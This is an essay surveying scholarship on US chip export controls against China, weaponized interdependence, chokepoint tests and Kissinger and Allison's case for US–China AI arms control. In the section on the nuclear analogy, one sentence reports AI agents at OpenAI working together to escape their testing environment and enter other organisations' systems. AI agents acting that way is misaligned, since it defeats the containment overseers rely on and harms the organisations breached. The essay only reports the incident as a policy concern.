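# International relations scholars on chip controls and AI arms control

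## Why chips became an instrument of state power: Chris Miller's "Chip War" and the US controls

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on semiconductor chips, and since 2018 the United States has used its power over the supply of those chips against China. In the same years, scholars and former officials have urged the two governments to negotiate limits on dangerous AI. Does US power over chips make an international agreement on AI more or less likely? The answer depends partly on how the chip industry came to give a few states so much power, which Chris Miller of Tufts University explains in his bestselling history *Chip War* (2022).

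Five terms recur in the debate. An export control is a rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence for it. It is most effective at a chokepoint, a stage in a supply chain or network that users cannot do without and that one state, or a few allied states, can close. Compute is the processing power, supplied by advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Arms control is an arrangement in which rivals agree, by treaty or tacit understanding, to limit weapons or dangerous technology while remaining rivals. Unlike an export control, it requires the rival's consent. An arms control regime is a lasting set of rules, checks and bodies through which states carry out those limits.

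### The supply chain

No country makes an advanced chip alone. Miller said in a February 2026 lecture that no single country can produce even a moderately advanced one, according to *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026).

Engineers begin by laying out a chip's billions of transistors with electronic design automation software. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, lead that market along with a US-based unit of Germany's Siemens. A newcomer would have to match the decades of work these firms have done with chip factories, because the software must encode what each factory can print.

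The next step is chip design, and Nvidia, another American company, is the dominant designer for AI. Its advantage comes only partly from hardware. In *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, a 2023 interview on Noahpinion, Miller told the blogger Noah Smith that Nvidia's processors are really set apart by CUDA, a programming interface that the company spent years and billions of dollars on and that everyone in the industry knows.

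To make a chip, a factory needs machines that deposit, etch and measure layers of material. Most of these machines come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The factory also needs lithography machines, which use light to print the chip's pattern. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines. ASML depends on two German companies, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, and on a subsidiary in San Diego for the light source.

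Nobody else has built such a machine, which Miller attributes more to the difficulty of making it reliable than to secrecy. ASML needed three decades, working closely with its customers. A rival would have to reproduce the smoothest mirrors ever made and then keep hundreds of thousands of components working at once. If 100,000 parts each failed once a year, something would break about every five minutes. Miller told Noahpinion that smuggling wouldn't work either, because ASML sells a few dozen advanced machines a year to a handful of customers, each machine takes several aircraft to transport, and ASML's own staff keep it running on site.

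In the last step, fabrication, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge processors, followed by Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Tools account for around 70 per cent of the cost of a cutting-edge factory and cost the same everywhere, so cheap labour does little to help a new entrant. China holds only a small portion of this chain, which Miller called surprising for a country with such vast manufacturing capacity.

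### The argument of "Chip War"

Miller builds his history on the claim that computing power has shaped military power. The early American chip industry grew by supplying chips for the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II missile. In 1972 US pilots used laser-guided bombs with simple electronics to knock out a bridge in North Vietnam that hundreds of unguided bombs had failed to destroy. Later in the decade, Pentagon planners drew on that lesson in a strategy to offset the Soviet Union's larger number of tanks with more accurate weapons.

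Miller accepts that most weapons use old, simple chips that China already makes, but he argues that militaries still need advanced ones. He told Noahpinion that militaries resemble carmakers. Most of the thousand chips in a car are basic, but the valuable functions need sophisticated chips, often in distant data centres that guide and train the system. He also conceded that losing access to any single chip would not halt China's military modernisation. Engineers can design around a missing part, though with worse performance, power use and reliability. His argument therefore supports the claim that controls can slow a rival down, but not that they can disarm it.

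The book's second theme is the concentration of chip production. Each generation of chips cost more to make than the one before, so firms dropped out or handed fabrication to specialists. By Miller's count, Taiwan came to supply 37 per cent of the world's new computing power each year. Companies seeking lower costs and better quality drove most of this concentration, with help from governments in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere that wanted a chip industry. Washington later used the resulting chokepoints as a weapon, though it had not planned them for that purpose.

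The Soviet Union is the book's main case of a great power that failed to catch up. Soviet leaders built a whole city for microelectronics, Zelenograd, and then ordered its engineers to copy American chips exactly. Spies could supply a chip or even a machine, but not the know-how about temperatures, chemicals and purity that a factory needed to make chips by the million. Because American firms kept shrinking their transistors, a faithful copy was out of date by the time it worked. Soviet industry also lacked a consumer market to practise on, and Western export controls through CoCom, the allies' Cold War committee for withholding technology, made machines and spare parts harder to get. The lesson for today is limited, because the Soviet lag had as much to do with the strategy of copying as with Western denial, and because China has an enormous electronics industry and engineers trained inside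 the Western supply chain, which the Soviet Union lacked.

In *Chip War*, Miller explains how chips became a source of power and how states compete for it. Arms control plays no part in his argument, and he proposes no agreement to limit how states use that power, so anyone who cites the book for or against an AI agreement is adding a premise of their own.

### The US rules from 2018 to 2026

The first Trump administration initially targeted individual companies. In April 2018 it cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from American suppliers for some months. In May 2019 it put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying a listed company without a licence. Huawei could still have its chips made in Taiwan until the Commerce Department closed that route in May and August 2020 with a version of the foreign direct product rule.

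The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. It can cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan even if the chip never enters the United States, though such a sale would ordinarily fall under Taiwan's jurisdiction. A chip can qualify if it is the direct product of American software or technology, or if the major equipment in the plant that made it is. Nearly every advanced factory uses American design software and tools, so nearly every advanced chip can qualify. Each version of the rule specifies which products, buyers or destinations it covers. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei because it could not run its factories without the American inputs.

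On 7 October 2022, three days after *Chip War* appeared, the Biden administration moved from restricting individual companies to restricting a whole country. Its rule required licences to sell China advanced AI chips, or equipment for factories making chips beyond set thresholds, such as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. It also restricted Americans from helping such factories. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) redrew the limits to cover them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Those revisions, in force from 17 November 2023, also applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. BIS issued new guidance on this point on 31 May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered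 Entities* (2026). In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) again widened the controls' reach outside the United States and added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

US policy then became less consistent. The Trump administration dropped BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme issued in the last days of the Biden administration. In November 2025, Washington suspended a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted firms for a year, as part of a deal that traded chip concessions for rare earths (Federal Register, 2025). In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put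 this into law in January. Officials now review applications for the H200 and its equivalents case by case instead of presuming refusal.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), introduced on 2 April, would instead tighten controls, targeting chipmaking equipment rather than chips. US agencies would list the equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot yet produce in high volume at comparable quality. The list must include every immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, the generation of lithography before EUV. Diplomats would then ask the allies that make such equipment to ban its sale to those countries and to refuse parts and servicing, including remote software updates, to advanced factories there. If an ally did not comply within 150 days, the United States would impose the restrictions on that ally's companies itself, claiming jurisdiction over any foreign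 machine that contains controlled American content. Factories in China that foreign companies already own and run would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

The text has since changed. Freifeld reported for Reuters that a narrower version in mid-April kept the countrywide limit on ASML's immersion machines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June draft for attaching the measure to the annual defence bill, set a 240-day deadline and replaced flat denial of licences with a presumption of denial. But in late November, Stan (2026) still gave the deadline as 150 days in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*.

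As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that his was the last approval leaders needed to add three chip bills to the defence package, and that they expected to release its text within days. The companion bills would bar sales of Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and, according to a summary posted by Senator Banks's office (2026), make companies track their AI chips abroad.

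The allies whose firms would bear the cost object to the bill. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if it passed he would ask Washington not to enforce it. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch on 30 November, and the EU trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). When several states control a chokepoint jointly, its strength depends on their agreement, and the bill would strain that agreement more than any earlier US measure.

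The newest restrictions already in force concern rented compute. Chinese companies that may not buy advanced chips have been able to use them over the internet, for instance in Malaysian data centres. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this, which took effect immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and similar countries must identify their end users (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, ABC News, 2026). The restrictions apply to centres that provide such companies with "significant volumes" of capacity (CNN, quoted in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need additional licences because of the risk of diversion, and sellers with deals under way have 90 days to obtain them (Johnson,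 *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

How long the rule will last is uncertain. BIS issued it on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, and advocates of a tougher line feared that he might trade it away, according to a New York Times story that IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) summarises. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

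### Do the controls slow China down or spur it on?

Miller has defended the controls since 2022. He gave Noahpinion three reasons for imposing them when Washington did: few other tools could affect Chinese military capability within five to ten years, some Chinese chipmakers were catching up with the help of imported machines, and merely threatening controls looked weak after the threat of sanctions had failed to deter Russia from invading Ukraine. He expected the controls only to delay China's progress. He also advised against major expansions for the time being, especially to older technology, which China could more easily replace.

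The best-known objection is that the controls defeat their own purpose, because China would have stayed dependent on American chips if it had kept access to them, and will now learn to make everything itself. Miller replies that China's push for self-sufficiency came before the controls. Xi and other Chinese leaders had been calling for an end to dependence since at least 2014 and were spending billions of dollars a year on it. Critics therefore have to show that the controls made Chinese policy more effective, and Miller had not seen anyone explain how. Funding did not seem to have risen, and Beijing already knew its weakness.

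This refutes the claim that the controls gave China its goal, but it is less convincing on whether they gave China the means to reach it. Before the controls, a Chinese company buying processors had no reason to choose a worse domestic chip over Nvidia's. A ban gives domestic producers customers they could not have won otherwise, along with revenue and practice. Miller partly concedes this in the same interview, where he says it is an advantage that Chinese money spent on American chips does not fund Chinese research. He called the policy at the time a "sweet spot" because China was held back at the frontier but still bought less advanced American chips.

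Chinese firms have since made progress but still lag, which fits both readings. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, about five years after TSMC began mass production at that level. SMIC had no EUV machine. It used immersion DUV machines and exposed the same layer several times, a slower method that spoils more chips, which is why the MATCH Act targets those machines and their servicing. But SMIC had already made a simpler 7-nanometre chip before October 2022, so that month's rule cannot have prompted the breakthrough, though the earlier measures against Huawei may have. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that generated the right light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028. Two months later, in the lecture that Regan describes,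 Miller said that China had yet to make the most advanced chips and equipment at home. Nobody can observe how Chinese firms would have done without the controls.

Miller has taken a harder line on the controls as Washington has relaxed them. After the H200 decision, he wrote in the Washington Post that Chinese access to advanced semiconductors endangers both national security and the American AI industry. According to his speakers' bureau's summary of the article, *Chris Miller: Trump's Nvidia Chip Decision Lands Hard* (2025), he pointed out that Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic had backed legislation to limit such sales, partly because they feared Chinese cloud competitors. By February 2026 he was suggesting that without the controls, China might already lead the world in AI.

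That is a larger claim than the one he made in 2023, and there is less evidence for it. His objection to the H200 sales fits only half of his earlier reasoning. The sweet spot required controls that limited China's progress, but it also required China to keep spending billions of dollars a year on American chips, which H200 sales would encourage. The MATCH Act is also hard to judge by that reasoning. It extends controls to an older generation of machines, which he had warned against, but only to machines that China cannot yet match, and his warning rested on China's ability to replace what it lost.

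## Weaponized interdependence: the theory, its fit to chips and its authors' warning

Miller's history shows how a few states came to control chokepoints in the chip industry, but it doesn't explain in general when such control gives a government power over others. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman proposed a general explanation in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). The title refers to a state using its authority over the hubs of economic networks to spy on others or cut them off.

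Farrell and Newman argued against a liberal tradition in international relations. Its best-known theorists, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, held that economic ties tend to make both sides vulnerable, which discourages coercion, and that inequalities within global networks would probably shrink over time. Farrell and Newman expected the inequalities to last and governments to exploit them.

### From networks to coercion

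The argument starts with the structure of networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks or firms, and the ties between them. A hub is a node with far more ties than most. Hubs emerge partly because newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that already have many ties. In the simplest model, a node with ten ties is ten times as likely to attract the next newcomer as a node with one, so early leads grow. Many services also become more useful as more people use them, and firms at the centre of a network learn more from their dealings than firms at the edge. Hubs can form without a government plan, because companies build them for profit or efficiency. To displace an established hub, a challenger must persuade many users to switch at once.

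A hub gives a state power only if the state has authority over it, because the hub is on the state's territory or because its laws apply to the hub's owners. The state also needs institutions, meaning laws and agencies that can make those owners hand over information or turn customers away. Where several states share authority over the hubs, they may have to act together.

A state that meets these conditions can gain two powers. The panopticon effect is the power to gather information from what passes through a hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch everyone. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny an adversary access to a network by controlling the network's hub. Both differ from older kinds of economic power, in which a country closes its own large market or withholds a good that only it supplies. A state that controls a hub can also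 cut its target off from third countries.

The targets then respond, whether by withdrawing from the network, building another or looking for ways to turn it against the stronger state. Farrell and Newman don't predict which response a target will choose, only that a state will stay in a network as long as it gains more than it loses by staying. They cite a precedent from before the First World War, when Britain had a near monopoly over the communications that international trade relied on and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded to Britain's hold on undersea cables by trying to develop wireless.

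### The tests on SWIFT and the internet

Farrell told the economist Paul Krugman in an interview that the idea grew out of earlier research on privacy disputes between the United States and the European Union (Krugman, 2026, *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*). One of those disputes concerned SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions.

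European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a single New York bank was developing. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it. In 1992 SWIFT refused to give its records to an intergovernmental body on money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. Washington's access to those records is an example of the panopticon effect. The chokepoint effect followed in 2012, when the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

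On the internet, the United States gained only one of the two effects. Much of the world's traffic passed through American companies, cables and data centres, and the National Security Agency collected it in bulk. But Washington had few legal means to make technology companies cut off other countries. Farrell and Newman take the contrast as support for their claim that controlling a hub is of limited use without the right institutions.

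The evidence is suggestive at best, and the authors call their two cases a "plausibility probe". The internet case is weaker because successive administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests. A government that does not want to cut others off will not do so even if its laws allow it, so the case cannot show that the United States held back because it lacked the necessary institutions.

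### ASML's machines as a worked example

Chips are a harder test of the theory because its authors developed it by studying networks that carry messages and data. They accept that it does not cover every market, such as oil, which has many suppliers and no single point of control. They say it probably fits "some globalized supply chains" but do not examine one.

ASML looks like a hub, since every leading-edge chipmaker buys its EUV machines, but its position rests on decades of accumulated skill. SWIFT became a hub because banks join it to reach the other banks already on it. A chipmaker gains little from a competitor's owning the same machine, beyond a shared contribution to the cost of developing it. This difference affects how a target can escape. China would have to persuade thousands of foreign banks to move together to replace SWIFT. A good enough substitute for ASML's machine is much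 harder to build than a messaging system, but China could order its own factories to use it at a loss, without needing anyone else to adopt it.

The network theory helps to explain how a third country can gain a say over a sale between two others. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, attributes the ban on selling EUV machines to China to US pressure on Europe. The United States had leverage because ASML depends on American-made parts. A simpler account, in which China just lacks a substitute for a Dutch product, would make the Netherlands the powerful party, even though the US government was the one that wanted the sales stopped.

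However, authority over the hub is divided. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and Washington also needs Japan's help to keep China from buying other chipmaking tools. Under the 2019 article's theory, states that share a hub must coordinate, but the article also describes a case in which the United States prevailed after coordination broke down. In 2018 the EU opposed new American sanctions on Iran, yet SWIFT removed the main Iranian banks under the threat of US penalties. The MATCH Act relies on similar pressure, since it would restrict allied toolmakers directly if their governments did not cooperate. Farrell and Newman would see a danger in that, because they thought the United States was most likely to lose its network power through the defection of its European allies, who control important hubs and could credibly build their own.

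The necessary institutions exist in both the United States and Europe, and the chokepoint effect has followed. The panopticon effect is much weaker. ASML's staff know where each EUV machine is and whether it is running, but China has none, so this reveals little about China. The US government may learn more from rented compute, now that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies have to identify their users. A Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine by late 2025, a response one would expect from a targeted country under the theory.

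### Which dependencies are real chokepoints?

A large market share can give a misleading impression of power, because a country can dominate a market without holding a chokepoint. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, gives the example of medical masks. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when Beijing curbed exports, American shelves emptied. But within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

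Edward Fishman, who directs a centre for geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, proposes three tests for a chokepoint. One country or a group of close allies must hold a near monopoly, typically around 90 per cent. Buyers must be unable to find a substitute in the short term. Closing the chokepoint must hurt the target far more than the state that closes it. Fishman applies these tests to Nvidia's chips and China's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. He does not discuss EUV machines, but the tests work for them too.

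| | Near monopoly? | Short-term substitute? | Who bears the pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Yes: ASML is the only maker | None on sale; China makes some advanced chips with older machines, at higher cost | China, gradually, as it falls behind in manufacturing; ASML forgoes sales |
| Nvidia's AI chips | Nearly: over 85 per cent of the market | Partial: weaker Chinese chips, or compute rented abroad | Chinese AI developers, but Nvidia loses revenue and its Chinese rivals gain customers |
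| Chinese rare earths | Yes: about 90 per cent of refining | Very little: a new mine typically takes nine years | Foreign manufacturers, within weeks; China forgoes modest export earnings |

EUV machines do better than Nvidia's chips on the first two tests, and rare earths do best on the third. Fishman reports that China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. He compares this with an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of neodymium alone would cut US output by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage because it leaves out the future sales China loses when frightened buyers look for other suppliers. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the damage would still be many times China's lost sales.

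The tests leave out speed, which matters a great deal in bargaining. Factories use up rare earths, so a halt in supply soon stops production. An EUV machine is a capital good, so a country that cannot buy one can keep making what it already makes and falls behind only as others advance. Nvidia's chips are in between, since those already in China keep working. The American chokepoints are therefore better suited to slowing a rival over several years, and China's rare earths to winning a concession quickly.

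Fishman also objects to the term "weaponized interdependence." "When they have a choice, states don't weaponize interdependence—they weaponize dependence," he writes. This is a fair correction to the name, but it does little to weaken the theory, because Farrell and Newman had already based their argument on unequal networks.

### A warning that officials took as advice

Miller reports in *Chip War* that an official in the first Trump administration called weaponized interdependence a "beautiful thing". The theory's authors had meant to expose a danger. Their 2019 article ends by warning that global supply chains "may unravel" and that the United States may slowly lose the power it was using so freely. They also observed that US action against ZTE seemed to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

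The US government had acted against both ZTE and Huawei before the article came out, so the article was not the cause of the policy. Officials found in it a name for what they were already doing.

Farrell and Newman expanded their history in the book *Underground Empire* (2023), and by 2025 they thought the danger had arrived. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, they argued that the United States must prepare for a world in which others hold chokepoints too. They also argued that the Trump administration was, as Farrell (2025) put it in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, "hopelessly ill-suited" to the task.

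### Chips for rare earths: the exchange of 2025

In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, and China responded by restricting exports of several rare earths. Within weeks, according to Fishman, Ford had temporarily closed a factory because it lacked magnets, and the arms maker Raytheon was searching for another source of a mineral it needed for cruise missiles. In April the US government also began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a weakened AI chip designed for the Chinese market, and in May it restricted sales of chip-design software.

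The two governments then negotiated. The United States scaled back its tariffs, and China agreed to allow rare earth exports again. In July the United States lifted the software restrictions and told Nvidia it would license H20 sales.

In a second round that autumn, the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to the affiliates of listed companies, and Beijing announced a plan to control products containing Chinese rare earths anywhere in the world. Both governments then suspended these measures, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200.

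The tariffs can be described as failed coercion, since Washington cut them without getting most of what it had demanded. That description fits the chip controls less well, because Washington attached no demand to the controls it imposed in 2022. Fishman distinguishes measures meant to change a government's behaviour from measures meant to weaken it, and he puts the chip controls in the second group. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said their purpose was to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

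The summer's events look more like bargaining. The H20 and software restrictions were only weeks old when the two sides began talks, so lifting them largely restored the position of early 2025 and left the main controls in place. The H200 decision went further because it relaxed a limit that dated from before the dispute. But rare earths may not be the whole explanation. Some officials in the administration already wanted to sell China more chips to get it "addicted" to them, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it. Chinese pressure probably helped the officials who favoured the concession anyway.

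There are also signs of deterrence, mostly of the United States by China. Some Trump officials have justified avoiding a confrontation by quoting the former Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide one's strength and bide one's time. The economist Adam Posen, whose argument Fishman reports, concluded in April 2025 that China held "escalation dominance", meaning it could answer any American economic weapon with a stronger one. He recommended easing tensions until the United States depended less on Chinese goods.

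Fishman disagrees because he thinks the dollar, advanced chip technology and jet engines are harder to replace than rare-earth refining, and that Washington lacks only the will to bear economic pain. He cites the 2018 action against ZTE, which brought the company close to collapse within weeks and led Xi Jinping to personally ask Trump for a reprieve. But that action targeted a single company, and Beijing did not retaliate by restricting rare earths. If Farrell and Newman are right about what China concluded from the episode, it also gave Beijing a reason to become less vulnerable to the same threat.

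Fishman himself points out that deterrence and attrition also require opposite policies. To deter an invasion of Taiwan, Washington should let China grow dependent on American technology and hold the threat of a cutoff in reserve, whereas to weaken China's forces before a war, it should cut off the technology now. An article in the magazine War on the Rocks presents Western-led supply chains as the most reliable deterrent available, given that the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026 produced no concrete framework on tariffs or export controls. That deterrent will last only as long as China needs those supply chains, and each new control gives China a reason to reduce its dependence on them.

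The 2025 truce between the US and Chinese presidents does not bind Congress, which is advancing the MATCH Act even though China might retaliate by withholding rare earths.

### Arms control for economic weapons

In the 2025 essay, Farrell and Newman propose "détente and arms control" for economic weapons. They returned to the problem in October 2026, in a Foreign Affairs essay with the political scientist Yeling Tan. Farrell explains there that most great powers have adopted what the three call the "chokepoint view". These powers see the world economy as a contest in which each should control as many chokepoints as possible and deny them to its rivals. The view appealed to both the Biden and Trump administrations, and it suits Xi too. The European Union is the exception, partly because it divides the relevant authority between Brussels and its member states.

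The strategy makes sense for any one government, but when all of them follow it, they create an economic security dilemma, a term Farrell credits to David Bulman and Matt Ferchen. Each state's effort to secure its own supply chains and leverage makes others less secure and leads them to respond in kind. The idea is modelled on the security dilemma that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed decades ago, in which states that arm only to protect themselves alarm their neighbours into arming too.

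Evidence of the spiral includes the number of new trade restrictions worldwide, which more than tripled between 2019 and 2024, according to Fishman's *The Age of Economic Warfare*. In his field manual, Fishman cites work by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on a "fragmentation doom loop". Each country that leaves a shared market makes it less valuable to those that remain, so more of them leave. Allies can draw one another into this loop without hostile intent, as when "Buy American" rules encourage "Buy European" ones.

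It is less clear how well the security dilemma describes the United States and China. In Jervis's model, two states that only want to be safe could both relax if each could convince the other of its intentions. But the declared aim of the chip controls was to keep a lead over China, so Beijing would be right to conclude that Washington wants to hold it back. Reassurance cannot remove that conflict, though an agreement might still limit the harm it does, as Cold War agreements did between governments that had good reason to distrust each other.

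Such an agreement would be hard to design because the weapons are ordinary industries. A rare-earth refinery normally supplies carmakers, but it becomes a weapon when an official withholds a licence. Negotiators could hardly count refineries as they once counted missiles, so they would have to limit conduct, for example by requiring notice before new controls or by exempting certain goods. Even then, a government could deliberately slow its licensing and blame the paperwork. The suspensions of late 2025 are the closest thing so far to such an agreement, but each side could end its own at any time.

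Fishman would first have Congress extend the existing exemptions for food, medicine and informational materials, and require its own approval before a president can impose sanctions in other protected sectors. He also wants limits on sanctions against treaty allies. These measures would be self-restraint rather than arms control, because no rival would have to give anything in return.

All these proposals would limit coercion but place no limits on AI. The United States and China could sign a pact on export controls and rare earths and still train whatever models they liked. An agreement to limit dangerous AI, likewise, need not stop them from denying each other chips and metals. The two aims may conflict, because if Washington promised to give up chip controls, it would lose leverage it might want in negotiations over AI.

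## Kissinger and Allison's case for AI arms control, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed since

The case for negotiating limits on AI itself reached a wide audience through Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on the Cuban missile crisis. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs on 13 October, Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to meet within weeks to discuss AI's dangers. Kissinger died the following month.

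### The argument and the proposals

Kissinger and Allison start from the Cold War. The American and Soviet arsenals held more than 60,000 nuclear weapons at their height, but the two governments found some common interests even while they raced. Neither wanted other states to get the bomb. Both would be in danger if rogue actors seized a weapon in either country, so each had a reason to tell the other how it guarded its weapons. They agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Some of this restraint came before mutual assured destruction, in which either side would be destroyed if it attacked the other.

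Kissinger and Allison wrote in 2023 that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and "mass computing capacity" to train the most sophisticated AI models. They argued that this gave the two governments a narrow window to set guidelines.

Kissinger and Allison reject three bolder ideas: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's proposal for a global governing body. All three would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. They argue that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. They cite, among other examples, Moscow's rejection of the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic weapons.

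They therefore want the leaders to talk first and build institutions later. Their proposals run roughly in this order:

1. Every company that can train new AI models sets up a group to study the human and geopolitical effects of its work.
2. The president and Congress appoint a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. It proposes mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model and continuous assessment of the computing power that training takes.
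3. Biden and Xi hold a private conversation, perhaps around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each explains how he judges the risks, what his country is doing to prevent catastrophic uses and how it keeps its companies from exporting danger.
4. The two leaders create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modelled on Track II diplomacy, in which people without official standing talk alongside governments.
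5. Countries with advanced AI programmes negotiate an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Kissinger and Allison devote one sentence of the essay to China's position in chips, writing that China "still lags in the technology to make advanced semiconductors" but has what it needs to move ahead quickly. They never discuss export controls, although Washington had restricted the sale of AI chips to China a year earlier. On 17 October, four days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions.

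Kissinger and Allison do not say whether Biden should have offered to relax the chip controls, kept them as leverage or left them out of the talks. This is a serious omission because their argument depends on chips. Computing capacity is part of the reason they count only the United States and China as AI superpowers, and the United States was trying to deny China that capacity. Had the controls worked completely, the United States would have had no equal to bargain with and little reason to bargain. If China overcame them, it would enter negotiations having just defeated an American attempt to hold it back.

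### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The Cold War supports the claim that rivals can cooperate while racing, but it also shows that such cooperation may do little to restrain them. The superpowers' nuclear arsenals peaked about two decades after the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests. Washington and Beijing also do not fear AI as both once feared nuclear war. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said it must develop under human control.

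Great powers do sometimes give up a threatening technology. Military technology specialists Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre list several weapons that states banned before they had come to rely on them, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. They argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially useful. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, for example, while the nuclear powers have kept their far more horrible nuclear arsenals. On this reasoning, Kissinger and Allison are right that neither the United States nor China will renounce AI in general, but the two might still give up particular uses of it.

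Kissinger and Allison themselves name three ways AI differs from nuclear weapons: private companies are developing it, it is digital, and it advances too fast for long negotiations.

Governments have the power to regulate private companies on their territory, as Washington has shown by telling Nvidia what it may sell. But they are reluctant to use it, because each fears that strict rules would make its own companies lose the lead. Meanwhile, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

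The speed of AI development is a harder problem. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty came into force about 25 years after the first bombs. Kissinger and Allison thought restraints on AI had to come before countries built it into their security systems, and cited experts who expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within five years. More than three of those years have passed. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, describes a recent incident in which AI agents at OpenAI worked together to break out of their testing environment and got into other organisations' systems.

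Hurried rules can also fail, because negotiators have to guess how a technology will develop. Before the First World War, European powers banned poison gas only when delivered in projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, which the wording allowed.

AI's digital nature is the biggest problem for the analogy with nuclear arms control. Inspectors could count missiles, but Kissinger and Allison concede that AI's major advances happen in people's minds and that outsiders can hardly observe its deployment.

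### Counting chips instead of models

One reply to this objection, which Kissinger and Allison do not make, is that although models are intangible, the chips that train them are physical, expensive and made in very few factories. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, compares chips to weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, which governments can track. Lamberth and Scharre also list limits on computing hardware as a possible means of verification.

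Such a scheme would need a register of advanced chips, a way to confirm that each chip is where its owner says it is, and a way to tell what the chips have been computing. The chokepoints that make export controls possible would also help in compiling the register.

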